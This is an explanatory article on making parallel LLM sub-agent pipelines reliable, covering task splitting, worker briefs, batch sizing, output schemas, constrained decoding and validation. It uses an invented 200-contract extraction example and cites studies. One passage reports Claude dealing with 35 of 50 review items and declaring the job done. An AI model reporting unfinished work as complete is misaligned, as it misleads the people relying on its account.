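# Reliability of parallel LLM sub-agents: checking, repairing and merging the outputs of a divided task

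## How a manager and its parallel workers divide a task

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues it. When a job is too big for one call to an LLM, developers divide it. A manager (also called an orchestrator or lead agent), which can be a model or an ordinary program, splits the job, gives the parts to many model calls that run at the same time, and combines the results. Each call that does a part is called a worker, or sub-agent. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares this arrangement to fan-out/fan-in in distributed computing. The arrangement is reliable to the extent that the combined result contains every part of the job and the parts are correct.

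### Calls, context windows and agents

A model call takes in text and returns text, and the model keeps nothing afterwards, so each call must include whatever it needs from earlier ones. The context window limits how much text a call can hold, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Willison (2025) saw getting around a 200,000-token limit as the main benefit of Anthropic's multi-agent research system, since each sub-task had its own window. The lead agent also saved its plan to a separate memory, because text beyond the limit was cut off and the plan could be lost with it.

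An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. When the model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a search, a surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A worker can be a single model call or a whole agent. Anthropic explains in its guide for developers that when the worker is an agent, only its final message goes back to the manager. This keeps the manager's context small, but the manager doesn't see the tool calls and results that led to the worker's conclusion.

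### The pipeline, with 200 contracts

In an invented example, a company wants a table of its 200 supplier contracts. Each contract needs one record with the contract number, the supplier, the end date, the notice period and the liability cap. At 8,000 tokens each, the contracts total 1.6 million tokens. The manager divides them among 40 workers, five contracts each, so each worker reads about 40,000 tokens. Each contract is an item, the smallest unit that somebody must account for. The fan-out, the number of workers that start from one point, is 40.

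Either code or a model can divide the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reserves the term "orchestrator-workers" for systems in which a model decides how to divide it, and recommends them where nobody can list the parts in advance. Its example is restructuring a codebase, which first requires understanding how the files depend on one another. The 200 contracts need no such analysis, so a few lines of code can split them into 40 batches.

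Next, the manager writes a brief for each worker with the instructions and the material. Worker 7 gets contracts 31 to 35, an explanation of the five fields, and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields and the values they may take. A worker normally starts with an empty context, so anything the brief leaves out is unavailable to it.

After the manager divides the task, the workers run, but not necessarily in parallel. The sample code in Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) runs them one after another and leaves parallel execution as an exercise. It makes one call for the manager and one for each worker, which would be 41 calls for the contracts.

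Schema validation checks whether an output has the right form, and reconciliation compares the items sent out with those that came back. An output can pass both checks and still be wrong, so the pipeline also needs a verifier, which may be a program, a test suite or another model, to check facts such as whether the notice period in contract 33 really is 90 days. Outputs that fail a check go into a repair round, where a worker redoes or corrects them and the checks run again. The last step is to merge the outputs. Code can combine 200 rows into a plain table, but a written summary of the company's exposure usually requires a model to read the records and write it.

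### How a return can fail

Between brief and final table, a batch can go wrong in several ways.

- Nothing comes back. The worker hits a server error or a rate limit, or the deadline passes.
- Something comes back that the next program cannot use, such as a record that breaks off in the middle, or a date field containing "see clause 14".
- The worker returns four good records for five contracts. If nobody counts, this is a silent omission: missing work that raises no error and leaves the output looking complete.
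- All five records arrive in perfect form, and one of them gives a notice period of 30 days where the contract has 90.
- The workers do their part and the merge spoils it, by dropping a batch, say, or by treating two suppliers with similar names as one.

An ordinary program tends to stop on an empty reply or a broken record, which alerts someone to the problem, but it will process a batch with missing items or a wrong notice period without stopping.

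Such omissions occur even in small extraction tasks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) had three model replicas extract H-codes (standard hazard codes for chemicals) and vote on the answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed only by returning no codes, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B only by leaving one out. The vote masked 36 of the 37 cases in which a single replica failed. The vote failed once, when a server error removed one replica and one of the remaining two omitted a code. The contract pipeline lacks this protection because only one worker reads each contract. Having three workers read every contract would add it, at roughly three times the price.

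A manager can lose information when it merges its workers' results. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as managers on eight kinds of task, and had a model grade how well each manager split the work, delegated it and combined the results. Combining consistently scored lowest, especially for the weaker models. A flawed plan can also cause losses. *OrchBench* (2026) collected faulty plans, including one in which several branches of the work never connect to the final step. The plan runs without trouble, but part of what the workers found never reaches the answer.

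### Why small failure rates matter

Say that a worker succeeds when it returns five complete and correct records, and that it does so with probability 0.97. If the 40 workers succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.97 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.97^40 ≈ 0.30

About seven runs in ten therefore contain at least one bad batch. The expected number of failed workers is 40 × 0.03 = 1.2. One run in eight or so has three failures or more. (The 0.97 is invented too, and real rates vary widely with the task.)

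A worker with a 0.97 chance of getting a batch of five contracts right gets each contract right about 99.4% of the time, assuming the same independence between contracts. To have a 95% chance of a clean run, the company would need workers that fail about once in 780 batches. Whether it needs a clean run depends on what the table is for. One wrong record will do little harm to an average contract length, but it could leave a costly contract off a list of every contract that expires this quarter.

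The chance that every batch is good rises a great deal if the manager can identify which workers failed. If it reruns each failed batch once, with the same 0.97 chance of success, the chance that a batch is still bad falls to 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. All 40 batches are then good with probability 0.96. But this calculation assumes that the checks catch every failure, and they tend to miss errors such as a wrong notice period in a well-formed record.

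It also assumes that workers' errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on voting among repeated calls, lists independence as its first assumption and justifies it by giving the calls different random seeds and sampling temperatures, the settings that vary a model's choice of words. Those settings don't remove causes of error that the calls share. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, one of the seven substances accounted for all of Gemini's failures, and three accounted for all of Qwen's. Splitting a job helps a little, since a single awkward contract reaches only one worker. But if 30 of the 200 contracts follow an odd template, or if the brief defines "notice period" badly, many workers will make the same mistake.

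A shared deadline can do more harm than a shared misreading of the task. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes the manager started 20 workers, all within 11 seconds, and then waited for the whole batch, assuming that a worker could take up to two hours. Two workers reported back. The deadline stopped the other 18, five of which had already written source files that the manager never looked at. The program built successfully and passed 92 of 440 tests. Even if each worker had an independent one-in-two chance of failing, 18 or more of the 20 would fail in only about two of every 10,000 runs.

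Shared causes don't change the average number of failures, but they make failures cluster in the same runs. If all 40 contract workers always succeeded or failed together, the expected number of failures per run would still be 1.2, but 97 runs in 100 would be perfect and the other three would return nothing usable. The 0.30 is therefore best read as a calculation about independent failures. A real pipeline has both independent and shared failures, though a total failure is easy to notice.

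### A current system: dynamic workflows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained dynamic workflows in late May 2026. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* defines these as JavaScript scripts that coordinate many sub-agents. The user describes a job in plain words, Claude writes a script for it, and a separate runtime executes the script in the background. GitHub's Copilot has since gained a feature of the same name. Sizikov (2026), in *Dynamic Workflows*, describes it as fixing the steps in code and using agents only for the parts that need judgment.

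The scripts rely on a few functions. `agent()` starts one worker with a clean context, a prompt and, optionally, a schema. If the worker's output does not fit the schema, the runtime has it try again. `parallel()` starts a set of workers and waits until all have finished, which programmers call a barrier. `pipeline()` moves each item in a list through a series of stages without waiting for the other items, so one can be in the second stage while another is still in the first.

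For the contracts, the choice between `parallel()` and `pipeline()` mostly affects timing. Suppose 39 workers finish in two minutes and the last one takes ten. With `parallel()`, the verifiers start at minute ten, while `pipeline()` sends each batch to its verifier as soon as it is ready. The merge has to wait for the last batch in either case, because the table must include all 200 rows. In both functions, a worker that fails permanently leaves an empty value in its place, and the run continues.

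By default, the runtime runs at most 16 workers at once, so 16 of the 40 contract workers would start and 24 would queue. A run can use up to 1,000 agents in total. A single call to `parallel()` or `pipeline()` accepts up to 4,096 items, and a longer list produces an error. Anthropic says this is because capping the list silently would drop part of the workload.

Tuggle and Chan (2026) give a small worked example in *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a tutorial with the same title as the documentation. They wrote an investor update for a fictional company with ten claims, deliberately making four contradict the source files and leaving two without a source. Claude wrote a 152-line script in which one worker extracts the claims, ten workers check one claim each, further workers try to refute every claim that passed, and a last worker writes the report. The run took two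 and a half minutes and cost $3.29.

### A plan in code and a plan in context

Without a workflow, Claude Code can still start sub-agents, but the model is the manager. It chooses turn by turn what to delegate, and every result goes into its context window. The list of unfinished batches exists only as text in that window. Tuggle and Chan point out that nothing guarantees the model will delegate every piece. There is also no guarantee that it will check anything. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a security review in which Claude deals with 35 of 50 items and declares the job done. The same article warns of goal drift, in which instructions such as "don't do X" can drop out as a long conversation is condensed to fit the window.

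In a script, the plan is a loop that runs once for each of the list's 40 entries, and the next line of code calls the verifiers. The script stores the records in variables, where code can count and compare them without using tokens, and only the final result enters Claude's context. If somebody stops the run and resumes it in the same session, finished workers can return their saved results.

Code guarantees only that the loop covers every file on its list. A model still wrote the script, and if it listed only 195 of the contracts, the loop will miss the rest. A script also cannot adapt in ways its author did not foresee, whereas a model reading results as they arrive might notice that a batch of scans is illegible and change course. Tuggle and Chan therefore recommend plain sub-agents when the plan should change along the way.

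The measurements so far are mixed. *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a codebase of 116,000 lines. A single agent found between 14 and 27 per run, while a dynamic workflow consistently found 66. That is a large gain on a job made of many separate searches, but the workflow still missed four bugs that only someone with a list of the hidden bugs would know about.

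Li and colleagues, who have no product to sell, found more uneven results. They ran Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks with and without workflows. On LoopsBench, a set of very long programming projects, workflows raised the number of solved tasks from two of 28 (7.1%) to six (21.4%). On SWE-bench Verified, where each task is one bounded repair, the share of solved tasks fell from 83% to 59% with workflows. Across the three coding agents in the study, parallel work used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens, and average running times rose. The most common coordination fault in Claude Code's runs was poor balance of effort, as when the manager launched so many investigations that the deadline passed before any agent had finished the program.

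## Splitting the task and briefing the workers

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens go to giving each worker its own copy of the background, exchanging messages to coordinate, and summarising results at every handoff. Anthropic notes that these systems also often take longer overall than one agent because they do so much more computation. The manager therefore has to decide whether to split the task at all before it looks for boundaries, picks a batch size, numbers the items and writes the briefs.

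### Whether to split

In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis advises companies to fold many of their sub-agents back into the main agent's loop. These include routers that pass on each request, planners, and specialists for one product or problem type, often built by separate teams until the system resembles the company's organisation chart. She recommends replacing them with one agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design frequently gave better results than either sub-agents or one giant prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. One customer found it roughly twice as fast as its multi-agent system, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026). The customers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check these results, but Anthropic charges by the token and so has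 little commercial reason to recommend fewer agents.

Sarkis would keep sub-agents in three cases: when an overfull context measurably degrades a single agent's work, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that can be discarded afterwards, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The 200 contracts in the invented example meet the first two conditions because they total 1.6 million tokens and most are unrelated. A company with six contracts, or 48,000 tokens, should probably put them all into one call.

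The decision to split a task can also become outdated as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers built context resets into the program around it. Programs like this assume limitations that later models may not have. A team that split a job a year ago because one agent couldn't handle it should occasionally try the job on one agent again.

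### Where splitting has helped and where it has hurt

*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on batches of 5 to 80 small clinical tasks, such as finding a research abstract, pulling a field from a discharge note or calculating a dose. Either a single agent received the whole batch and all the tools, or an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool. As batches grew from five tasks to 80, accuracy across the four models fell from 90.6% to 65.3% with separate workers and from 73.1% to 16.6% with a single agent. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 96% in both arrangements with five tasks. With 80, it scored 91.4% with separate workers and 33.9% as a single agent.

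All four models are small or old by late 2026 standards. With two of them, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, many large single-agent batches returned no usable output, so part of the collapse probably reflects lost batches rather than wrong answers. Accuracy also fell with separate workers, even though each worker saw only one task regardless of batch size. The orchestrator is a likely cause, because it had to handle the whole list and merge the replies. In the contract pipeline, code can handle the list and merge the replies instead.

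The single agent also used far more tokens, which seems to contradict Anthropic's estimate. On 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini used 60,000 tokens with separate workers and 3.9 million as a single agent. An agent sends its whole history to the model at every turn. If the number of turns and the length of the history both grow with the batch, total token use grows roughly with the square of the batch size. When the batch grew 16-fold, from 5 to 80 tasks, token use rose about 16-fold with separate workers and 156-fold with the single agent.

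Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, got the opposite result on questions that require chaining several facts. They gave a single agent and several multi-agent designs the same total budget of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, while a design in which a planner divided the question among parallel workers averaged 34.2%. The parallel design scored higher at 100 tokens, but that budget was too small for useful reasoning in any design. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

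Their explanation starts from a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The reason is simple. Anyone who holds C could write the same messages and then decide exactly as the manager would, so the best possible decision from C is at least as good as the best from M. In the contract pipeline, M is the set of records. If a worker writes "30 days" and drops a clause that raises the period to 90 after the first year, nobody can recover the clause without going back to the contract.

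The theorem covers a model that makes full use of C. Real models fail to use some of the information in long or cluttered contexts, so the comparison becomes one between M and a degraded version of C, which the inequality does not rank. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that splitting becomes competitive as the single agent's use of its context gets worse. Klang and colleagues' batches of 80 look like such a case.

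*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. The single agent solved 76.65% of 3,302 problems. EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, solved 79.70% but used 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent. The other five designs scored 1.71 to 8.76 points lower than the single agent. One of these was ChatEval, whose agents discuss an answer, and it used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent. Between its first and final answers to 371 maths problems, ChatEval went from right to wrong on 36 and from wrong to right on six.

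Most of these designs put several agents on one problem, so they are a poor guide to splitting 200 contracts among 40 workers. Jarvis is the closest to a manager with workers. It plans a task, hands out the parts and writes a response from the results. It scored 69.32% on the ten benchmarks, seven points below the single agent. On GAIA, 165 tasks that involve web searches, opening files and other tool use, it came first with 46.67% against the single agent's 37.58%, and it used 28% fewer tokens. EvoAgent scored slightly below the single agent on GAIA. The GAIA comparison is based on a single run.

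Two properties of the task explain most of this disagreement: whether one part needs another part's answer, and whether the whole task is too much for a single context to handle well. Multi-hop questions are short and each step depends on the one before, whereas the clinical tasks were independent and 80 of them together overloaded one agent. KIberblick's *Agenten-Teams* (2026) summarises a Google and MIT study of 260 configurations, in which the effect of using several agents ranged from +80.8% on financial reasoning that divides easily to −70.0% on planning problems with dependent steps.

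Rose, Laws and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect of size when they tested *APWA*, a system for jobs that divide into many independent parts. They gave the same jobs to APWA and to a single call, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. One job was to summarise literary works of increasing length, and the other was to remove personal details from growing numbers of records. They scored the summaries on overlap with reference summaries and the removal job on accuracy in finding the personal details, leaving out runs that produced no output.

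| Job | Single call: runs without output | Single call: score | APWA: runs without output | APWA: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Romeo and Juliet* (166 kB) | 0% | 0.433 | 0% | 0.424 |
| *The Dynasts* (942 kB) | 60% | 0.210 | 0% | 0.419 |
| *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (10.5 MB) | 100% | none | 0% | 0.232 |
| 64 records | 0% | 0.775 | 0% | 0.759 |
| 512 records | 0% | 0.162 | 0% | 0.772 |
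| 4,096 records | 100% | none | 0% | 0.544 |

Splitting gained nothing on the smallest jobs, and it made *Romeo and Juliet* take 157 seconds instead of 19. With 512 records, the single call still returned an output every time, but its score had dropped from 0.775 to 0.162. A company that monitored only for crashes would not have noticed a problem until a much larger job failed outright.

Building software is usually poorly suited to splitting, because the parts of a program depend on one another. KIberblick reports an October 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built 50 web applications, first alone and then as leads with up to five sub-agents. The teams scored 0% to 9% higher than the models working alone, at 1.8 to 5.1 times the cost, and only the 9% gain was larger than the noise.

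### Finding the boundaries

Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it needs rather than by type of work. If the contracts were divided by type of work, with one worker looking for end dates, another for liability caps and so on, all five workers would have to read all 200 contracts. That would take 8 million tokens in total, and each worker would need every contract in its context. Dividing by contract takes 1.6 million tokens, because only one worker reads each contract.

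The same mistake is common in software. Anthropic tried a team made up of a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The tester didn't know why the implementer had made certain choices, so the agents had to keep explaining things to each other. It is better for the agent that builds a feature to write its tests too. Separate research topics, such as the Asian and European markets, can go to different agents, and so can components with an agreed interface. Parts that need constant consultation should stay with one agent. So should parts that share a changing state, because two workers editing the same file can undo or block each other's changes.

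The contracts are divided well if worker 7 can complete its five records without knowing anything that another worker finds. Suppose 12 of the 200 documents are amendments to earlier contracts. Contract 33 sets a notice period of 30 days, and document 112 changes it to 90. Worker 7 returns 30 for contract 33, and worker 23 returns 90 for document 112. Both have read their pages correctly, but the table gives the wrong notice period for contract 33. To prevent this, a quick first pass could group the documents by supplier and send each contract to the same worker as its amendments, even if that makes the batches unequal.

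It would be risky to rely on the agents to piece such facts together afterwards. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had groups of four agents choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also held facts of its own that together showed the other option was better. After a discussion, groups running the model Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents in the groups could talk to one another, which the contract workers can't do.

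### Choosing the batch size

A worker with five contracts is a single agent with five tasks, so Klang and colleagues' single-agent results are also evidence about batch size. GPT-4.1-mini showed no loss in performance at five tasks. Across the four models, the gap between the two arrangements widened once batches passed ten. These results don't establish a batch size for contracts, because contracts are much longer than those tasks and newer models can handle more.

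The effect of batch size on the number of tokens processed depends on how the worker gets its material. The table below assumes a hypothetical brief of 1,500 tokens plus 8,000 tokens per contract, and ignores the workers' output. In one column, the manager pastes the contracts into the brief and the worker makes a single call. In the other, the worker opens the contracts one at a time and each call repeats everything it has read so far, so a worker with *b* contracts processes 8,000 × *b*(*b* + 1)/2 tokens of contract text.

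| Contracts per worker | Workers | Longest context (tokens) | Total tokens, contracts pasted in | Total tokens, contracts opened in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 9,500 | 1.90 million | 1.90 million |
| 5 | 40 | 41,500 | 1.66 million | 5.10 million |
| 20 | 10 | 161,500 | 1.62 million | 17.10 million |
| 50 | 4 | 401,500 | 1.61 million | 41.10 million |

If the manager pastes the contracts into the briefs, giving each worker more than five saves almost nothing. If the workers open the files themselves, large batches quickly become expensive. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the context is just as long. Small batches also leave the manager less to redo after a crash, because the work on five contracts is lost rather than 20.

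Larger batches have advantages, though. A worker that reads several contracts can apply the same reading of "notice period" to all of them and may spot that one is an amendment to another. Using fewer workers also leaves fewer outputs to check and merge. With a limit of 16 workers at a time, 200 single-contract workers would need 13 rounds of roughly equal length, while 40 workers with five contracts each would need three. Five per worker is a reasonable place to start. The company could then try batches of one, five and ten on contracts whose details it already knows, and keep the largest size at which accuracy doesn't drop.

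### Numbering the items

Before dividing the task, the manager needs a list that gives every contract a permanent number. Code should build the list from the files, because a model can skip some. The brief includes each contract's number, and the worker returns it with the record.

But the list itself may be incomplete, in which case some of the work is never assigned. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the ordinary parallel setup, researchers assigned each agent a part of the code to search. In the other setup, 45 agents received the same general prompt and shared a forum. They chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws and the coordinating group found 266. About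 half of the group's findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents had been told to search.

Those independent agents could have worked perfectly and still missed all the flaws outside their directories. But the assignment doesn't explain the whole difference. The group used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and inside the core directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and the independent agents found nine that the group missed.

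One weakness of letting agents choose where to look is that copies of one model tend to choose alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. For a job such as the contracts, fixed assignments better ensure that an agent reads every known file. It makes sense to add one or two workers who have no assigned files and instead search for contracts missing from the list.

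Suppose the company drew up its list from its "Supplier contracts" folder, and nine more agreements are in the legal department's email. The pipeline sends out 200 contracts, gets 200 records back and reports that nothing is missing. Checking the returns against the list cannot reveal the other nine. Comparing the list with an independent source, such as the payment ledger, could, since most suppliers the company pays regularly should have a contract.

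### Writing the brief

The brief has to make sense on its own. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend giving each sub-agent a bounded question, selected evidence, a budget and a stopping rule, and asking for a result that outlasts the conversation, such as a file or a cited report. The slides advise passing on "evidence, not history", since a fresh agent has no need to defend the first agent's reasoning. Willison (2026) published a standing instruction from his coding agent's memory, which tells the agent to delegate coding work to cheaper models with a self-contained prompt and to keep the judgment, review and synthesis for itself.

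An invented brief for worker 7 might read:

> Contracts 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 are attached in full. Return five records, one per contract, each with its contract number. "Notice period" means the notice our company must give to end the contract without cause. Ignore notice periods for breach. If a contract does not state a field, write "not stated". If you cannot read the passage, write "unreadable". List any amendment or side letter that a contract mentions but that is not attached. Do not open other files. Stop when you have returned all five records.

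Stating the number of records lets the worker check that it has returned them all. A contract can contain several notice periods, so without the definition each of the 40 workers would have to guess which one the company wants. The two labels for missing values distinguish a bad scan from a contract without a liability cap. The request for unattached amendments lets worker 7 flag document 112 even if the grouping step missed it.

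The manager should copy the definition word for word into all 40 briefs. A model that rewrites its instructions for each worker can drop a condition, and two workers may then follow different rules. A bad definition copied into every brief would mislead every worker, so it is worth sending out two or three batches and reading the results before starting the rest.

### How APWA prepares and checks its subtasks

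In APWA, the system that Rose and colleagues tested on records and literary works, the manager is a model that writes one template for all the briefs, with placeholders that code fills in for each row of a table. For the contracts, the table could have 40 rows, one for each batch. The manager examines tables through tools that return counts, samples and summaries, because even a list of identifiers can overwhelm a model when there are thousands of items. Magentic-One, an older multi-agent system in the same tests, didn't have this protection. On the Roman Empire job, one of its agents tried to page through more than 2,500 documents and used over 6.5 million tokens before the run timed out.

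The manager first writes a plan that includes how to partition the data. It can also write an output contract, which lists the tables that must exist at the end and, optionally, their columns and number of rows. The filled-in subtasks then go into a staging area, where the manager can remove some or clear them all. Before anything runs, a separate step checks whether sending out the batch fits the task, the plan and the output contract. If it doesn't, the manager must keep preparing.

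Each subtask in the batch gets up to three attempts, to handle temporary faults such as a dropped connection. If a worker runs as a full agent, a program checks its output against a schema before the manager receives it. A failure reaches the manager only after all the attempts have failed. When the manager declares the job finished, code compares the tables with the output contract and returns the job to the manager if a table is missing or has the wrong number of rows.

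That last check would catch a manager that stopped after 35 of the 40 batches, provided the output contract requires 200 rows. But the manager writes the output contract and can change it during the run. If it accidentally filters out five supplier contracts at the start and then sets the requirement to 195 rows, the check will still pass. The company should therefore set the 200-row requirement where the model can't change it.

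APWA's workers cannot communicate with one another, so it suits only jobs whose parts are independent. On one such job, writing short reports on 10, 20 or 100 topics from web searches, it always scored above 0.975 for both completeness and content. It did worse on the 4,096 records, where its score for having the right columns and number of entries averaged 0.900 with a standard deviation of 0.300. Nine perfect runs and one run with a score of zero would produce those figures. The failure rate was still 0% because every run returned some output.

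## Specifying the output format and checking it

Code can reject a badly formed output only if someone has defined a well-formed one. For the contracts, that definition is the schema sent with each brief. Davis, on GitHub's blog, treats typed schemas as the minimum for multi-agent work, because without them field names and data types change from one message to the next. A schema can restrict what a worker can write, or a program can check the finished text against it. Either way, the manager gets records it can load into a table.

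### A schema for one contract record

Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema, a standard for describing JSON. JSON is a text format of named fields that many programs use to exchange data. This invented schema covers a contract's number, supplier and notice period. The end date and liability cap would follow the same pattern as the notice period.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
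  "required": ["contract_number", "supplier", "notice_period"],
  "properties": {
    "contract_number": {"type": "integer"},
    "supplier": {"type": "string"},
    "notice_period": {
      "type": "object",
      "additionalProperties": false,
      "required": ["quote", "status", "days"],
      "properties": {
        "quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
        "status": {"enum": ["found", "not_stated", "unreadable"]},
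        "days": {"type": ["integer", "null"]}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The contract number lets the manager match each record to its list. The `required` lines catch a record that lacks a field, and `additionalProperties: false` catches one with an extra field. Because `days` must be an integer or null, "see clause 14" fails, and code can sort the contracts by notice period. But a notice period of "three months" has no exact number of days, so the brief has to say how to convert it.

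The `status` field includes the brief's two labels for missing values. The `quote` field holds the sentence the number came from, which code can search for and a person can check in seconds. The quote comes before the number so that the worker copies the sentence before choosing a value. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the Claude API writes required fields in the order the schema lists them.

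### Leaving room for "unknown"

Suppose contract 34 has no notice clause, and the schema's only field is a required integer called `days`. Worker 7 then can't return a valid record without making up a number. It might well return 30, which looks plausible and passes validation.

Anthropic advises developers to make a field optional if the information may be missing, so that the model does not have to invent a value. But an absent field could mean either that the contract has no such clause or that the worker did not look for one. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extracting data from PDFs, therefore distinguishes between a value, an explicit null and a missing field. It counts a missing field as an omission if the document gives a value, and a supplied value as a hallucination if the correct answer is null. In the contract table, a required `status` field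 preserves the same distinction.

It also makes the schema easier to enforce. The Claude API accepts at most 24 optional fields per request, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar the API builds from the schema. It also accepts at most 16 fields that can hold more than one type, such as "integer or null". The full contract record would have six of these, a value and a quote for each of three facts. A schema that defines the record once and reuses it for a list of five would still have six, but one that spells out all five records would have 30 and exceed the limit.

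A model might not decline even when it has the option. Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave three open models requests that the available tool could not help with. Qwen3-8B correctly called no tool in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. The company should include a few contracts without a notice clause when it tests the brief.

### Restricting what a worker can write

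A model writes one token at a time. Constrained decoding intervenes at each of those steps.

1. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at any point in the output.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token it could write next.
3. The software sets the probability of each token that would break the grammar to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1.
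4. The software picks a token from those that remain, and the process repeats until the record is complete.

Say worker 7 has reached the `days` field for contract 33 and assigns a probability of 0.60 to "90", 0.30 to "three" (as in "three months") and 0.10 to "30". These numbers are invented. The grammar rules out "three", which leaves a total probability of 0.70. Dividing by that total raises the probability of "90" to 0.86 and that of "30" to 0.14.

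Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula. Let P(Y) be the probability that the model would write the output Y without the mask, and let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. With the mask, an output that fits the schema has the probability

P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z is greater than 1, so the mask can't make the correct output less likely, as long as the schema permits that output and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. But the same is true of wrong outputs that fit the schema. In the example, the chance of a usable correct answer rises from 60% to 86%, and the chance of a wrong answer that looks fine rises from 10% to 14%. Without the mask, the other 30% of outputs would have failed visibly.

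The masking slows generation somewhat. In Luv Verma's tests on the serving engine vLLM, throughput was 1.05 to 1.27 times as high without the constraint as with it. Compiling the grammar can take longer. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema with one tool, XGrammar, and 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average with another, Outlines. The Claude API keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so it makes sense to send all 40 workers the same schema. A schema for worker 7 that allowed only contract numbers 31 to 35 would catch a wrong number earlier, but every worker would then need its own grammar.

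Providers enforce only part of JSON Schema while the model writes. The Claude API doesn't support minimum or maximum values for numbers, limits on text length, or a minimum list length other than 0 or 1, so it can't force worker 7 to return five records. Anthropic's helper libraries mostly work around this by removing the unsupported rules from the schema and adding them to the field descriptions. Helpers that validate the response check it against the original schema.

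Output can break even the supported rules. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal overrides the schema, but the web request still counts as successful. An output that reaches its token limit stops there, even if it is incomplete. Claude may also change the capitalisation of an allowed value, typically in a word that follows a space. The schema above therefore uses `not_stated`, with an underscore, and code should ignore capitals when comparing these values.

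### Checking afterwards and asking again

The other method lets the model write freely, validates the result and sends any errors back. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents, does this with a tool call. The developer supplies a schema, and the SDK adds a `StructuredOutput` tool to the session. The agent reads files or runs searches as usual, then calls this tool with its finished record. If the record fits the schema, the developer receives it in the `structured_output` field. If it doesn't, the agent gets an error and calls the tool again.

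If the SDK runs out of retries, the run ends with `error_max_structured_output_retries` (Anthropic, *Get structured output from agents*), and the manager receives no record. The same error can occur without any validation failure if a switch to a fallback model withdraws a finished output and nothing replaces it.

A run marked `success` may also lack an answer. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting* gives the example of a schema that no output can satisfy, such as one with conflicting length limits. The run ends without a validation error, and the only sign of the failure is that `structured_output` is absent. A run can also be marked `success` when its last request to the model ended in an error or a refusal, but then a separate flag, `is_error`, is true. The manager should therefore accept a batch only if the run is marked `success`, `is_error` is false and `structured_output` is present.

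The SDK's validator ignores JSON Schema's `format` keyword, so it would accept "next spring" as the end date even if the contract schema specifies `"format": "date"`. Before version 2.1.205, the SDK also silently ignored an invalid schema and returned ordinary text. It now stops at startup with an error.

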